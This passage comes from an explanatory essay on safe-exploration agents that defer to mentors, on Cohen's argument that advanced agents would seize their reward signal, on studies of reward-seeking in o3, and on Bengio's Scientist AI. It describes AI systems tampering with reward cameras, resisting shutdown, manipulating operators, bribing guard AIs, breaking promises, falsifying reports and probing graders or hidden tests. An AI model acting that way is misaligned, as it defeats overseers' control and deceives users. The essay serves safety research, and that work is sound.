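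$$\beta=\sum_{m\ge 1}\;\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\;\frac{\eta}{m}\,\mathrm{IG}_{m,k}\Big\}$$

Here IG with subscripts m and k is the expected information gain from m steps of mentorship beginning k steps ago, and η is a constant that sets how readily Mentee defers. The terms with k above zero let Mentee continue a period of mentorship that it could have begun earlier.

If η is 0.1 and Mentee expects to learn 5 bits from a single step, the one-step term adds 0.25 to the chance of deferring. At 10 bits the term reaches its cap of 0.5, which is also the cap for Inq's one-step expeditions. When Mentee has little left to learn from the mentor, every term is close to zero.

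This rule is adapted from Inq, but Inq searches for the most informative plan it can find. Mentee counts only what it expects to learn from following the mentor, so it never searches for a clever experiment. (Scientist AI would divide the work the other way, with people running experiments that the AI proposes.)

If Mentee's foresight stays bounded, with probability 1 its chance of deferring goes to zero and its policy becomes at least as good as the mentor's. As with Inq, there is only a finite amount to learn, so Mentee's chance of deferring can't keep returning above any fixed level. Once it has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict the reward the mentor's policy would bring. It can also predict the results of its own policy, so it wouldn't keep choosing a policy that does worse. An agent that always deferred would also match the mentor, but it could never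 do better and would take up all the mentor's time.

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in the grid of 100 squares where Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling fell into traps. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee assumed that in each square the mentor chose evenly among some subset of the four directions. That allows 15 possibilities per square, or 15¹⁰⁰ possible mentors. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than the other three agents and its mentor, and it deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps. It lost some reward because the mentor sometimes led it away from a high-reward square, and its planning method was slow to bring it back.

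So a mentor who knows only what to avoid can be enough, at least in a small world. But Cohen and colleagues point out that only Mentee's exploration is safe. When Mentee acts on its own, it may generalize badly and destroy itself. Like asymptotic optimality, the guarantee measures Mentee's performance only from the situation it has reached, even if that is a trap.

### Acting only as the advisor might

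Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, compares the agent with the best policy followed from the start, so falling into a trap counts against it in full. This requires more of the mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor. In every state, the advisor must avoid actions that lead into traps and must take the best long-term action with probability above some ε.

The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the world and what the advisor might do in each state. At regular intervals, it picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its beliefs, and starts following the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action in the current state under every hypothesis it hasn't yet ruled out. If so, the agent goes ahead, since a good advisor never risks a trap. Otherwise, it delegates the step to the advisor.

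This agent can sometimes take an action in a state where it hasn't seen the mentor take it, which makes its rule a little more permissive than Cohen and colleagues' description, that it acts only as it has seen the mentor act in that state. Suppose a driving agent has two hypotheses, that the mentor sometimes swerves at each junction or that the mentor only ever brakes. If the mentor swerves once, that rules out the second hypothesis, and the agent knows that swerving is safe at every junction.

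The agent also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η, which lets it take small risks. With N hypotheses, the chance that it discards the true one is at most η(N − 1), or 0.9% for ten hypotheses and a threshold of 0.001.

Kosoy bounds the number of delegations by counting information, much as Russo and Van Roy do for bandits. The agent delegates only when its hypotheses differ about what the advisor might do, so it learns from each delegation, on average, an amount at least proportional to ηε. It starts with ln N nats of uncertainty, so on average it delegates at most about ln N/(ηε) times, ignoring constant factors. If the advisor takes the best action half as often, the agent may have to delegate twice as many times.

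With suitable settings, looking 10,000 times further ahead lowers the bound on the agent's average loss tenfold and raises the bound on delegations tenfold. The agent can far surpass its advisor. In a bandit, for example, which has no traps, an advisor who pulls arms at random is good enough. But the proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the settings depend on how far ahead the agent looks.

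### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Outside small models, an agent rarely meets the same state twice. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove a guarantee for infinitely many states. Before acting, their agent looks for a similar situation in which the mentor took the action it is considering. If it finds none close enough, it asks. This depends on an assumption they call local generalization, that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably applies to a 3.1 mm spot.

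The agent's average reward approaches what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, and it asks less and less often. How quickly it becomes self-sufficient depends on n, the number of dimensions in the description of a situation. Over T steps, the bound on the number of questions grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). After a million steps, the bound on the share of steps with a question falls to about 3% of its initial value when n = 1, but only to 53% when n = 10. If the agent needed hundreds of numbers to describe its situation, the bound on that share would barely fall in that time.

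An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), shows that some such assumptions are unavoidable. It proves that, in general, any agent that asks for help less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even with local generalization and a mentor who would certainly avoid catastrophe. Its positive result, like the later paper's, requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn.

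### A pessimist that respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, deal with the danger that Mentee leaves open, which is what the agent does when it acts for itself. Their agent ranks its models of the world by probability and takes them from the top until they cover more than a fraction β of its belief. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among those models. (This β is unrelated to Mentee's chance of deferring.)

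Suppose a familiar plan yields a reward of 0.6 under every model. A new plan yields 1 under a model with 97% of the agent's belief, and 0 under a model with the other 3%. AIXI expects 0.97 from the new plan and takes it. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 also takes it, because the first model alone holds more than 95% of the agent's belief. With β = 0.99, the agent must also consider the second model, which makes the new plan's worst case 0, so it keeps to the familiar plan.

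To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero. As with Mentee, its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and its chance of deferring goes to zero.

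The main safety result is that if β is high enough, the agent will probably never cause an event that has never happened before, though the mentor might. The designers don't have to describe such an event, or even think of it, as long as a program could recognize it within certain limits of time and memory.

The proof uses a model much like the hell that can stop AIXI from experimenting. For any event E, the agent considers a model that matches the real world until E happens, then gives a reward of 0 forever. Until E happens, this model makes the same predictions as the true model, so its weight stays a fixed fraction c of the true model's weight. If β is high enough, the agent always includes this model when it calculates worst cases, so any action that would cause E has a worst case of 0. The agent chooses another action, or defers to the mentor if every action has a worst case of 0.

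If the true model starts with weight w, the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most (1 − β)/(cw). If w and c are both one in a thousand, the agent would need β = 0.99999999 to keep this probability below 1%. A long initial period of mentorship would probably raise the weight of the true model and allow a lower β.

A pessimistic agent can still behave differently from its mentor. Cohen and Hutter imagine a mentor who chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, where heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives a reward of 1/2. However high β is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. An observer who tracks the choices will eventually be 99% sure that the coin is biased, which would have been unlikely if the mentor had made every choice.

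This is consistent with the safety result, which covers only who takes the last step toward an event that has never happened before. The observer's certainty is such an event, so the result implies that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably leave the mentor to make the choice that finally convinces the observer. An agent could therefore spend a long time leading up to an unprecedented event before an ordinary action by the mentor completes it.

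Cohen and Hutter hope the agent would also outperform a human mentor at real tasks. They argue informally that people often miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real, given what they have seen, and that a 99% pessimistic agent would exploit these patterns. They offer no tractable algorithm for a powerful version of the agent.

### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar effect with a simpler method. Their agent is a version of AIXI whose real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but whose prior allows rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number. Once the agent has come to expect high rewards, it has little to gain from trying something new, and it can't rule out that doing so would bring a large loss.

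For example, suppose L is 999 and the agent receives a steady reward of 0.9. A new plan would bring either a reward of 1 forever or a loss of 999 per step forever. If the probability of the loss is p, the plan is worth

$$1\times(1-p)-999\,p=1-1000\,p$$

The agent prefers its steady 0.9 unless p is below 1 in 10,000. If the worst possible reward were 0, it would accept any p below 1 in 10.

A large enough possible loss could paralyze such an agent, or leave it choosing among options that all look terrible. So at each step the agent checks the value of the best policy it can find, and if that value is −1 or lower, a mentor takes that step instead. In the example, this happens once every available plan carries about a 1 in 500 risk of immediate and permanent loss.

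The share of steps spent on these handovers shrinks toward zero over the agent's lifetime. Let γ be the discount factor, which is the weight of each reward relative to the one before, and let w be the prior weight of the true world. The expected number of safety handovers over an infinite lifetime is at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w). With L = 999, γ = 0.99 and w = 1/1,000, that is about 690,000 steps. The bound grows in proportion to L, so making the agent more cautious can take more of the mentor's time.

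The agent also hands over at random, because otherwise it might never learn what its mentors can do. At step t, unless a random handover is already under way, it starts one with probability t^(−1/3). It picks a mentor according to preset probabilities and lets that mentor act for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. With γ = 0.99, the schedule works out roughly as follows, leaving aside the safety handovers:

| Step | Chance of starting a random handover | Length in steps | Share of steps the mentors take |
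|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 1 in 10 | 115 | 93% |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 | 230 | 70% |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 345 | 26% |
| 1 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 461 | 4% |

The mentors' share goes to zero, but an agent on this schedule would rely on them for most of its first million steps. Ebtekar and Cohen chose the schedule to prove a theorem, and a practical system might need much less help from mentors.

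The theorem is that the agent achieves regret of order T^(2/3+ε) against its best mentor, for any ε above zero. More exactly, this limits how many of the first T steps find the agent at least ε worse off than if it followed the best mentor from there, ignoring mentors it almost never picks:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{number of steps } t\le T \text{ with } \max_\tau V^{\tau}_t-V_t\ge\varepsilon\big]}{T^{2/3+\varepsilon}}\;\to\;0$$

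Here V^τ is the value of following mentor τ from step t, and V is the value of the agent's own policy. T^(2/3) grows more slowly than T (it is 10,000 when T is a million and a million when T is a billion), so the share of bad steps shrinks toward zero.

The exponent of 2/3 balances two parts of the bound. If the agent hands over to a mentor with probability t^(−a) at step t, the number of exploration steps grows roughly as T^(1−a). A larger a makes handovers rarer, which leaves the agent less sure what its mentors could achieve, and this part of the bound grows as T^(2a). The two parts grow at the same rate when a = 1/3. As with Mentee, the comparison starts from the situation the agent is in at the time.

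The safety result covers any event E that a program can recognize. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that can check whether E has just happened. If

$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

where C is a constant that is the same for every event, then the optimizing policy never causes E before a mentor has. The proof again uses worlds that look normal until E and terrible afterwards. A simple event gives such worlds enough weight that the possible loss pulls the value of causing E down to −1 or below. The agent avoids the action if it has a better one, and otherwise hands over.

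A single precedent doesn't necessarily allow the agent to cause an event itself. If L is 1,000 times the minimum for some event, the optimizing policy can't cause any of the event's first 36 occurrences, even if mentors caused all the earlier ones. The result is also stronger than the one for the pessimistic agent, because it holds with certainty and the required L doesn't depend on how much weight the agent gives the true world.

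Each additional bit in an event's description doubles the L needed to prevent it. An event that takes ten more bits to describe needs an L about a thousand times as large, which also raises the bound on safety handovers by about the same factor. The guarantee may therefore not cover harm that only a long description could specify.

### What the mentor costs

An agent that leaves exploration to a mentor learns about unusual actions only as often as the mentor tries them. If the mentor runs a trial once in 1,000 steps and the agent defers on 7% of steps, the agent sees the trial about once in 14,000 steps. If no mentor would ever run it, the agent may never learn what it would show. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad. If reaching a superhuman level of performance counts as a simple unprecedented event, and no mentor can reach it, the agent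 can't either. They suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, provided that someone can verify that those mentors are safe.

A quantilizer's base distribution imposes a similar limit, but it continues to cap how often the agent can take a rare action, however good the results. Mentee can take a rare action every time once it has learned from its mentor that the action works. Mentorship is therefore much better for using discoveries, but worse if the reward is flawed.

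For example, the mentor might happen to choose a harmful plan that scores highest by exploiting a flaw. A quantilizer would still choose that plan only rarely, but Mentee could see its high reward while deferring, then choose it at every opportunity. The Golden Handcuffs agent could do the same once its mentors had set enough precedents. Between handovers these agents are still maximizers, and they are cautious about what is new to them, which may be quite different from what is harmful.

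The safety of these agents also depends on their mentors. A mentor only has to choose safe actions when asked, not recognize every dangerous plan. That is easier in some ways, because people avoid many complicated disasters by never thinking of the steps that lead to them. But a mentor may take over in a situation it would never have entered, like a driver who gets the wheel halfway through a skid. Ebtekar and Cohen note that each mentor inherits the past actions of the other policies, and that researchers need to study whether mentors can stay safe under those conditions.

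None of the guarantees for general environments comes with a practical algorithm. The Golden Handcuffs agent isn't computable. Ebtekar and Cohen hope neural networks can approximate it, but they haven't tested this. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) studies how far such guarantees hold when an agent's predictions are only approximately right. It shows that a small error can reverse a decision when two options are nearly tied. An agent that hands control to its mentor at a fixed value could therefore make the wrong choice whenever its estimate is close to that value.

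The optimizing policy in Golden Handcuffs also plans as if no handover will happen. Ebtekar and Cohen compare this to an older off-switch idea, in which the agent plans as if nobody will press the button. They expect their design to be more robust because a fall in the agent's estimate triggers the handover, so nobody has to notice a problem first.

But a handover controls only the original agent. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that the agent might create a successor that lacks its constraints and that a mentor might be unable to stop. The safety result rules this out only if no mentor has already done something similar and a short enough program can recognize when the agent builds a successor. Neither condition is easy to guarantee for an agent whose mentors write and run software every day.

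## Agents that test what produces their reward

An agent knows how much reward it has received, but it may not know what the reward depends on. If it maximizes reward, it has a strong reason to find out. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that this uncertainty can lead a capable agent to take control of the reward signal.

### The box and the camera

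In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The designers hope the agent will raise the number by improving the world.

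Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. The distal hypothesis is that its reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that its reward equals the number the camera records. The two numbers are the same while nothing blocks the camera, so watching for longer can't show which hypothesis is right, just as more patient records couldn't show whether the drug worked. But suppose the agent holds a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens while the box shows 0.6. It receives a reward of 1, which refutes the distal hypothesis.

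The engineers could have predicted this result, because they connected the camera to the agent. The agent has made no error, and better reasoning would only lead it to the same conclusion sooner. Cohen and colleagues add that no observation can refute the idea that the reward signal is itself the goal.

Under the proximal hypothesis, the agent's best plan is to control what the camera records and stop anyone from interfering. Like the pink-car agent, it can always do more to secure its goal. Cohen expects it to keep working even if that only cuts its risk of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million. Cohen and his coauthors conclude, as reported in The Decoder, that humanity would probably not survive if a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind were deployed.

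Other goals can create the same problem. An agent that uses recordings of people's behavior to infer what they want could try to control the recordings, and one that seeks information gain could tamper with the source of its information.

### What the argument assumes

Cohen lists six assumptions in the interview. The right-hand column gives cases where each could fail.

| Assumption | Where it could fail |
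|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do | Narrow tasks that a fixed routine can handle |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Agents deliberately designed to plan differently |
| It doesn't start out thinking the distal hypothesis far more likely | Chess programs |
| Experiments cost it little | Agents that care only about their next few rewards |
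| Some course of action would give it secure control of its reward | Agents in a sealed room |
| It can defeat less capable opponents if winning is possible | Agents no more capable than the people opposing them |

A simple example shows how the third and fourth assumptions interact. Suppose honest work brings a reward of 0.6 per step under both hypotheses. Controlling the camera brings 1 per step if the proximal hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. The agent has T steps left, gives the proximal hypothesis a small probability p, and must give up one step's reward to run the test. Without the test it works honestly and gets 0.6T. With the test it expects (T − 1)(0.6 + 0.4p), so the test is worth running if

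$$p>\frac{1.5}{T-1}$$

The experiment is worth running with 5 steps left only if the agent assigns the proximal hypothesis a probability p above 0.375, but with a million steps left, 1.5 in a million is enough. The reward lost to the experiment therefore hardly matters to an agent that plans far ahead, unless it considers the proximal hypothesis extremely improbable.

A prior like AIXI's favors hypotheses with short descriptions. If the proximal hypothesis takes ten more bits to describe than the distal one, the agent needs about 1,500 remaining steps for the test to be worth running. If it takes 100 more bits, the agent needs about 2 × 10³⁰.

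Cohen thinks a chess program would be in the second position. The hypothesis that winning brings reward is much simpler than one about a planet with a computer on it that can register a win that never happened. But an agent that does varied work in the real world has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so for such an agent the proximal hypothesis may need only a few more bits. The third assumption is therefore most plausible for the agents that would be most useful.

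One of the interviewers suggested covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that this message has to reach the agent too, perhaps through a button. The agent could then adopt the hypothesis that reward is what the camera records unless someone presses the button. This hypothesis is slightly more complicated than the earlier one, and he thinks many such changes might add up to a strong enough bias. But if each exception adds only a few bits, designers would need a great many exceptions.

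The fifth assumption matters just as much. Suppose that an attempt to control the camera succeeds with probability s, and that if it fails, people shut the agent down and it gets nothing. Trying to control the camera is better for the agent than honest work only if s is above 0.6. Below that, the agent would work honestly whatever the test showed, so the test has no value to it.

Designers could try to keep s low. Cohen proposes sealing the agent in a room with a human operator, letting it act only by displaying text, and having it care only about rewards it receives before the operator leaves. The agent might still manipulate the operator into giving undeserved rewards, but it would have no reason to influence what the operator did afterwards. Cohen doesn't trust somewhat less advanced AI agents to guard a very advanced one, because the more advanced agent could offer them secure control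 of their own rewards in exchange for not interfering.

### Caring about the box itself

Designers might instead try to make the agent care about the number on the box. It would then treat the sheet of paper as something blocking its view. Cohen doesn't rule this out, but he has seen no convincing way to turn an instruction such as "make the world better" into a program that chooses actions accordingly.

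An agent that cares about the true reward still has to find out what that reward is. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* describes a house robot that receives the maximum reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. The robot may suspect that this reward is false, but it could equally suspect the reward it gets for baking cakes. If any reward could be false in any way, then for every possible world there is another that produces the same observations but has the opposite true rewards. The paper proves that under these conditions every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

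The robot can do better if it learns about each place from other places, for example by asking someone in the kitchen whether it should be in the shower. If reports from at most two places are false, the robot can trust the majority of reports from five places, because at least three are true. Further inquiry then leads the robot toward the true reward. But the designers have to be right about how many places can produce false reports, and an agent that maximizes the signal would still have a reason to control all five reports.

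### Would a mild agent run the test?

A satisficer might run the test. In the example with 0.6 per step, with p = 0.01 and T = 1,000, honest work meets a threshold of 0.5 per step, so the agent doesn't need to run the test. If it runs the test anyway and the result favors the proximal hypothesis, controlling the camera also becomes acceptable. An agent that picks evenly between acceptable actions then controls the camera half the time, but one that keeps its current plan until that plan falls below the threshold goes on working honestly.

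A slightly higher threshold removes this protection. Testing first, and taking control if the result favors it, earns an average reward of about 0.603 per step. If the threshold is 0.602, honest work can't meet the threshold, and only a plan that includes the test can. A small error in setting the threshold could therefore turn a harmless satisficer into one that has to investigate its reward and exploit what it finds.

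A quantilizer could easily run the test, since people often cover a lens to check a camera. People seize a camera permanently much less often, and the b/q bound keeps that action rare for the quantilizer too, whatever the result of the test. The bound helps much less against ordinary dishonesty. If people would falsify the figures used to judge them 2% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 might do so 20% of the time.

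Cohen also points out that a base distribution from a model trained to imitate people may give a bizarre plan a probability of one in a million only because the model can't rule the plan out. If q is one in a trillion, b/q is a million, so the bound no longer limits anything and the agent is effectively a maximizer. He suggests using an imitator that gives probability only to actions it is confident a person would take, and otherwise asks for a demonstration.

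The base distribution also has to include policies that get their reward in different places, as it does for the general quantilizer in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. The paper explains that if many routes lead to the same false reward, most high-scoring policies may exploit it, so choosing among them at random doesn't help.

### Do trained systems pursue reward?

AIXI maximizes reward by definition, but a system trained with rewards may not. The AI researcher Alex Turner made this objection in "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022). An interviewer on Hear This Idea compared such training to breeding dogs by picking the best of each litter. The breeder's choices shape the dogs without the dogs having to know or care about them.

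Suppose training has produced a robot that cares about watering plants. It could learn something from the test with the sheet of paper, but the test would have no value to it, because it would water the plants whatever the result. According to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Turner thinks the premises needed to make reward the target are too narrow to apply to future, more powerful systems. The question also mentions a reply from the writer Gwern, who argues that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms.

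Cohen's main reply concerns agents that must work out their goal as they go. An agent playing a series of unfamiliar video games has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what counts as success, and it may be able to interfere with that observation. The reply is a good one for such agents, but it doesn't cover a system whose goal was already fixed by training.

Cohen also doubts that a system could collect far more reward than any person without trying to. Evolution seems to be a counterexample, since it selected people for leaving descendants and most people don't make that their aim. He answers that evolution is slow and couldn't prepare people for sperm banks, whereas a training algorithm can test a system on imagined situations. But such testing favors reward-seeking systems only if pursuing reward and pursuing the intended goal would lead to different actions in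 some of those situations.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Unlike dogs, language models have read about rewards and graders before anyone trains them with rewards. It is hard to tell from a model's behavior whether it pursues reward, because whenever the grader rewards helpfulness, a model that aims to please the grader acts just like one that aims to help its users. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated these two motives in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by giving models false beliefs about what different parties wanted.

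The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of Python code and the users preferred another, and in the other copy's documents these preferences were swapped. The documents described only what each party wanted and didn't mention how an AI behaved. If each copy writes in the style that the grader prefers in its own documents, the model is sensitive to its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

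Changing beliefs about one party alone didn't work. In early tests, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must want it too, and adopted it. Putting two parties in direct conflict removed this ambiguity. The researchers also preferred training to stating the grader's wishes in a prompt, because a model might disbelieve the prompt or recognize it as a test.

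They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, which served as a control. This trend was clear on some tests and weak or uncertain on others. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, the models' preferences changed little.

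Another experiment tested the model's honesty by requiring it to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. The figures show how often it broke that promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so the large gap arises mainly because it broke its promise less often when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, which gave the models an incentive to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

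The method also gave sensible results on models with known tendencies. A model that outside researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points on short tasks, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second pair of models, the figures were 15 and 2. But a model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tests, which Højmark and colleagues attribute to weak training and the original model's bias. The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways.

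The researchers told the models what the grader rewarded, so the models ran no experiment to find out. But the late version often acted differently depending on what it believed about the grader, so such information could be useful to it. This is evidence against the idea that trained models are indifferent to reward. It doesn't show whether they want approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, or whether they would seize control of the reward signal.

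Some models already look for this information themselves. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, versions of o3 searched for or read the grader in up to a third of samples. In an evaluation by the research group METR, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports METR and Redwood Research's finding about the OpenAI agents that joined the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face: their most common reason for joining was to learn how their scorer worked.

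Cohen doubts that his argument would apply to agents too weak to take over the world, because people would shut them down for doing anything that looked bad. But the threat of shutdown deters only an agent that cares about rewards it would receive after being caught. A model that cares only about its score on the current task has little reason to fear being shut down once it has that score, though it also has little reason to take over the world. A short horizon may therefore prevent the worst outcome in Cohen's argument while leaving small-scale tampering worthwhile.

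## Scientist AI and the experiments it proposes

An agent that maximizes reward has a reason to find out where its reward comes from and take control of it. A system that collects no reward and takes no actions would lack that reason, and people could act in its place. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. It would learn to explain data and estimate probabilities, and would suggest experiments for people to run. The proposal, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is still a research plan, but it is the most developed attempt to get strong inference without an agent.

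### The research cycle

Scientist AI has a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. It keeps many competing theories and gives the most weight to short ones that fit the data well. When the theories disagree, an experiment generator samples experiments whose results would help tell them apart, and a harm check removes dangerous or unethical ones. People carry out or simulate the rest and add the results to the data, and the cycle repeats.

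The harm check allows for vagueness in safety rules. A rule against endangering the public, for example, may or may not forbid releasing modified mosquitoes. The system estimates the probability that the release breaks the rule under at least one plausible reading, and blocks the release if that probability is above a threshold.

The cycle can weigh only the theories that the system has found. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, because there may always be another peak to find. They would give the system every existing scientific theory as a hypothesis. But if the true theory is still missing and all the others predict the same result for an experiment, that experiment will appear worthless.

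### Scoring experiments that nobody has run

There are far too many possible experiments to list, so Bengio and colleagues would train the generator, a neural network, to propose experiments more often when they are expected to yield more bits of information about the theories. Calculating this expected information exactly for each experiment would require going through a great many combinations of theories and outcomes, so a second network, the estimator, learns to predict it from a description of the experiment.

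The estimator learns from simulations. For each training example, an exploratory version of the generator proposes an experiment ξ. The system draws a relevant theory θ at random according to its current beliefs, then draws an outcome y that the theory predicts. The estimator's target for this example is

$$\log_2\frac{p(y\mid\theta,\xi)}{p(y\mid\xi)}$$

The numerator is the probability of the outcome if the drawn theory is true, and the denominator is the outcome's average probability over all theories. A single target can be positive or negative, but the average of many targets is the expected information gain.

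In the earlier example, a drug either works or is useless. Suppose the two theories are equally likely, and the proposed experiment is to give the drug to one randomly chosen patient. The patient will recover with probability 0.8 if the drug works and 0.6 if it is useless.

| Theory drawn | Outcome drawn | Share of examples | Target in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug works | Recovery | 40% | 0.193 |
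| The drug works | No recovery | 10% | −0.585 |
| The drug is useless | Recovery | 30% | −0.222 |
| The drug is useless | No recovery | 20% | 0.415 |

The weighted average is 0.035 bits. If the proposal is only to observe a patient who has already chosen to take the drug, both theories predict recovery with probability 0.8, so every target is 0. From examples like these, the estimator learns to score the trial higher than the observation before any patient has taken part.

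The generator then learns from the estimator's scores through a method called a GFlowNet, which trains a network to sample objects with probability proportional to their scores. This training is all simulated, so the generator is not rewarded for anything that happens in a real laboratory. But its proposals are only as good as the theories and probabilities used in the simulations.

### Sampling instead of maximizing

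Suppose 999 experimental designs are each expected to yield 1 bit of information, and one harmful design is expected to yield 2. A maximizer picks the harmful design every time. A generator that samples designs in proportion to their expected information picks it with probability 2/1,001, or about 0.2%.

Sampling also helps an inquiry recover from a mistaken belief. If the system gives the true theory a probability of only 0.001, an experiment that would settle whether the theory is true is expected to yield 0.011 bits, compared with 1 bit for an experiment that settles an evenly balanced question. A maximizer would put off the first experiment as long as any higher-scoring one remained, but the sampler would choose it about once for every 88 times it chose the second.

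This mildness depends on a setting that designers can change. Bengio and colleagues mention in their discussion of searching for explanations that adjusting a GFlowNet's "temperature" can turn it into an approximate optimizer. In the example with 1,000 designs, raising every score to the tenth power before sampling increases the chance of picking the harmful design from 0.2% to 51%, and raising every score to the twentieth power increases it to 99.9%. Designers who want faster progress have a reason to move the setting that way.

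The generator also lacks a quantilizer's base distribution of ordinary actions. Suppose 1,000 of a million possible designs are trials of a kind that scientists already run, with an expected yield of 1 bit each, while the rest are strange and have an expected yield of half a bit each. The generator then proposes a strange design 99.8% of the time because there are so many of them. The harm check therefore has to catch dangers that a base distribution would have kept rare. Designers could multiply each score by how common the design is among existing experiments, but that would make new kinds of experiment rare too.

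### Information about what?

The experiment that gives the system the most information may be useless to the person who consulted it. Suppose a doctor asks whether a drug works, and the system's theories also differ on ten unrelated yes-or-no questions about soil bacteria. A soil survey that settles all ten could yield up to 10 bits of information, while a decisive drug trial could yield at most 1. Bengio and colleagues expect that systems specialized in one field could support most research, and a system specialized in medicine would not propose the soil survey. The designer could also score experiments by how much they reveal about the doctor's question, and the survey would then score zero because it is unrelated to the drug.

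Scoring experiments by their relevance to a question doesn't in itself give the system a goal in the world. The trial gets the same score whether or not the drug works, and whatever the doctor does afterwards. If the designer scored experiments by the value of information instead of in bits, someone would have to supply a utility function, and the generator would search for the experiments that best served that function.

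But scoring an experiment by how well it answers a question can reward it for changing the answer, as with the blue dye in Carr's urn. If a manager asks how many beds in a ward will be occupied in March, closing the ward settles the question completely. A score based on information about theories of how illness spreads would give this plan no credit, but many questions people ask are about things an experiment can alter.

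Bengio and colleagues warn that a system designing experiments might try to tamper with its sources of information gain. They propose excluding such tampering from the scope of the experiment and modeling the system's own computations as outside the hypothetical world. No experiment inside that world can reach the system's code or memory, so a plan to make the system more certain by rewriting them gets no credit for information gain.

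This protects the system's code but not the ward, which is inside the hypothetical world. To protect the ward, someone has to rule out closing it, or ask how many beds would be occupied if nobody interfered. That requires foreseeing which kinds of interference matter.

Problems also arise when a hypothetical assumption contradicts the data. The system would then have to divide zero by zero to find a conditional probability, and any answer would satisfy its training objective. Bengio and colleagues propose rejecting questions whose premises are impossible or extremely improbable, and having a second copy of the system judge whether releasing an answer could do harm.

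### Training on a fixed dataset

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the Predictor, the part of the design that estimates probabilities. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset that separates facts from claims. If a company announces that its product is safe, the dataset records that the company said so, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the product is safe. The aim is for the Predictor to learn about people's goals without adopting them.

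The central requirement is consequence-invariant training, which means that the training process must not reward, penalize, rank or select a Predictor because of the effects of releasing its answers, whether those effects are real, predicted or desired. The Predictor may still forecast effects. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a software patch. The Predictor can estimate the chance that the patch will interrupt an essential service, but causing an interruption would not improve its training score.

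An example in the 2026 paper on the Predictor illustrates why accuracy alone isn't enough. A marker on a number line moves one step right or left each turn. It moves right with whatever probability the Predictor announces, as long as that is between 1/4 and 3/4, so any forecast in this range is correct. A Predictor could therefore keep the marker near position 5 by announcing 3/4 whenever the marker is to the left of 5 and 1/4 whenever it is to the right.

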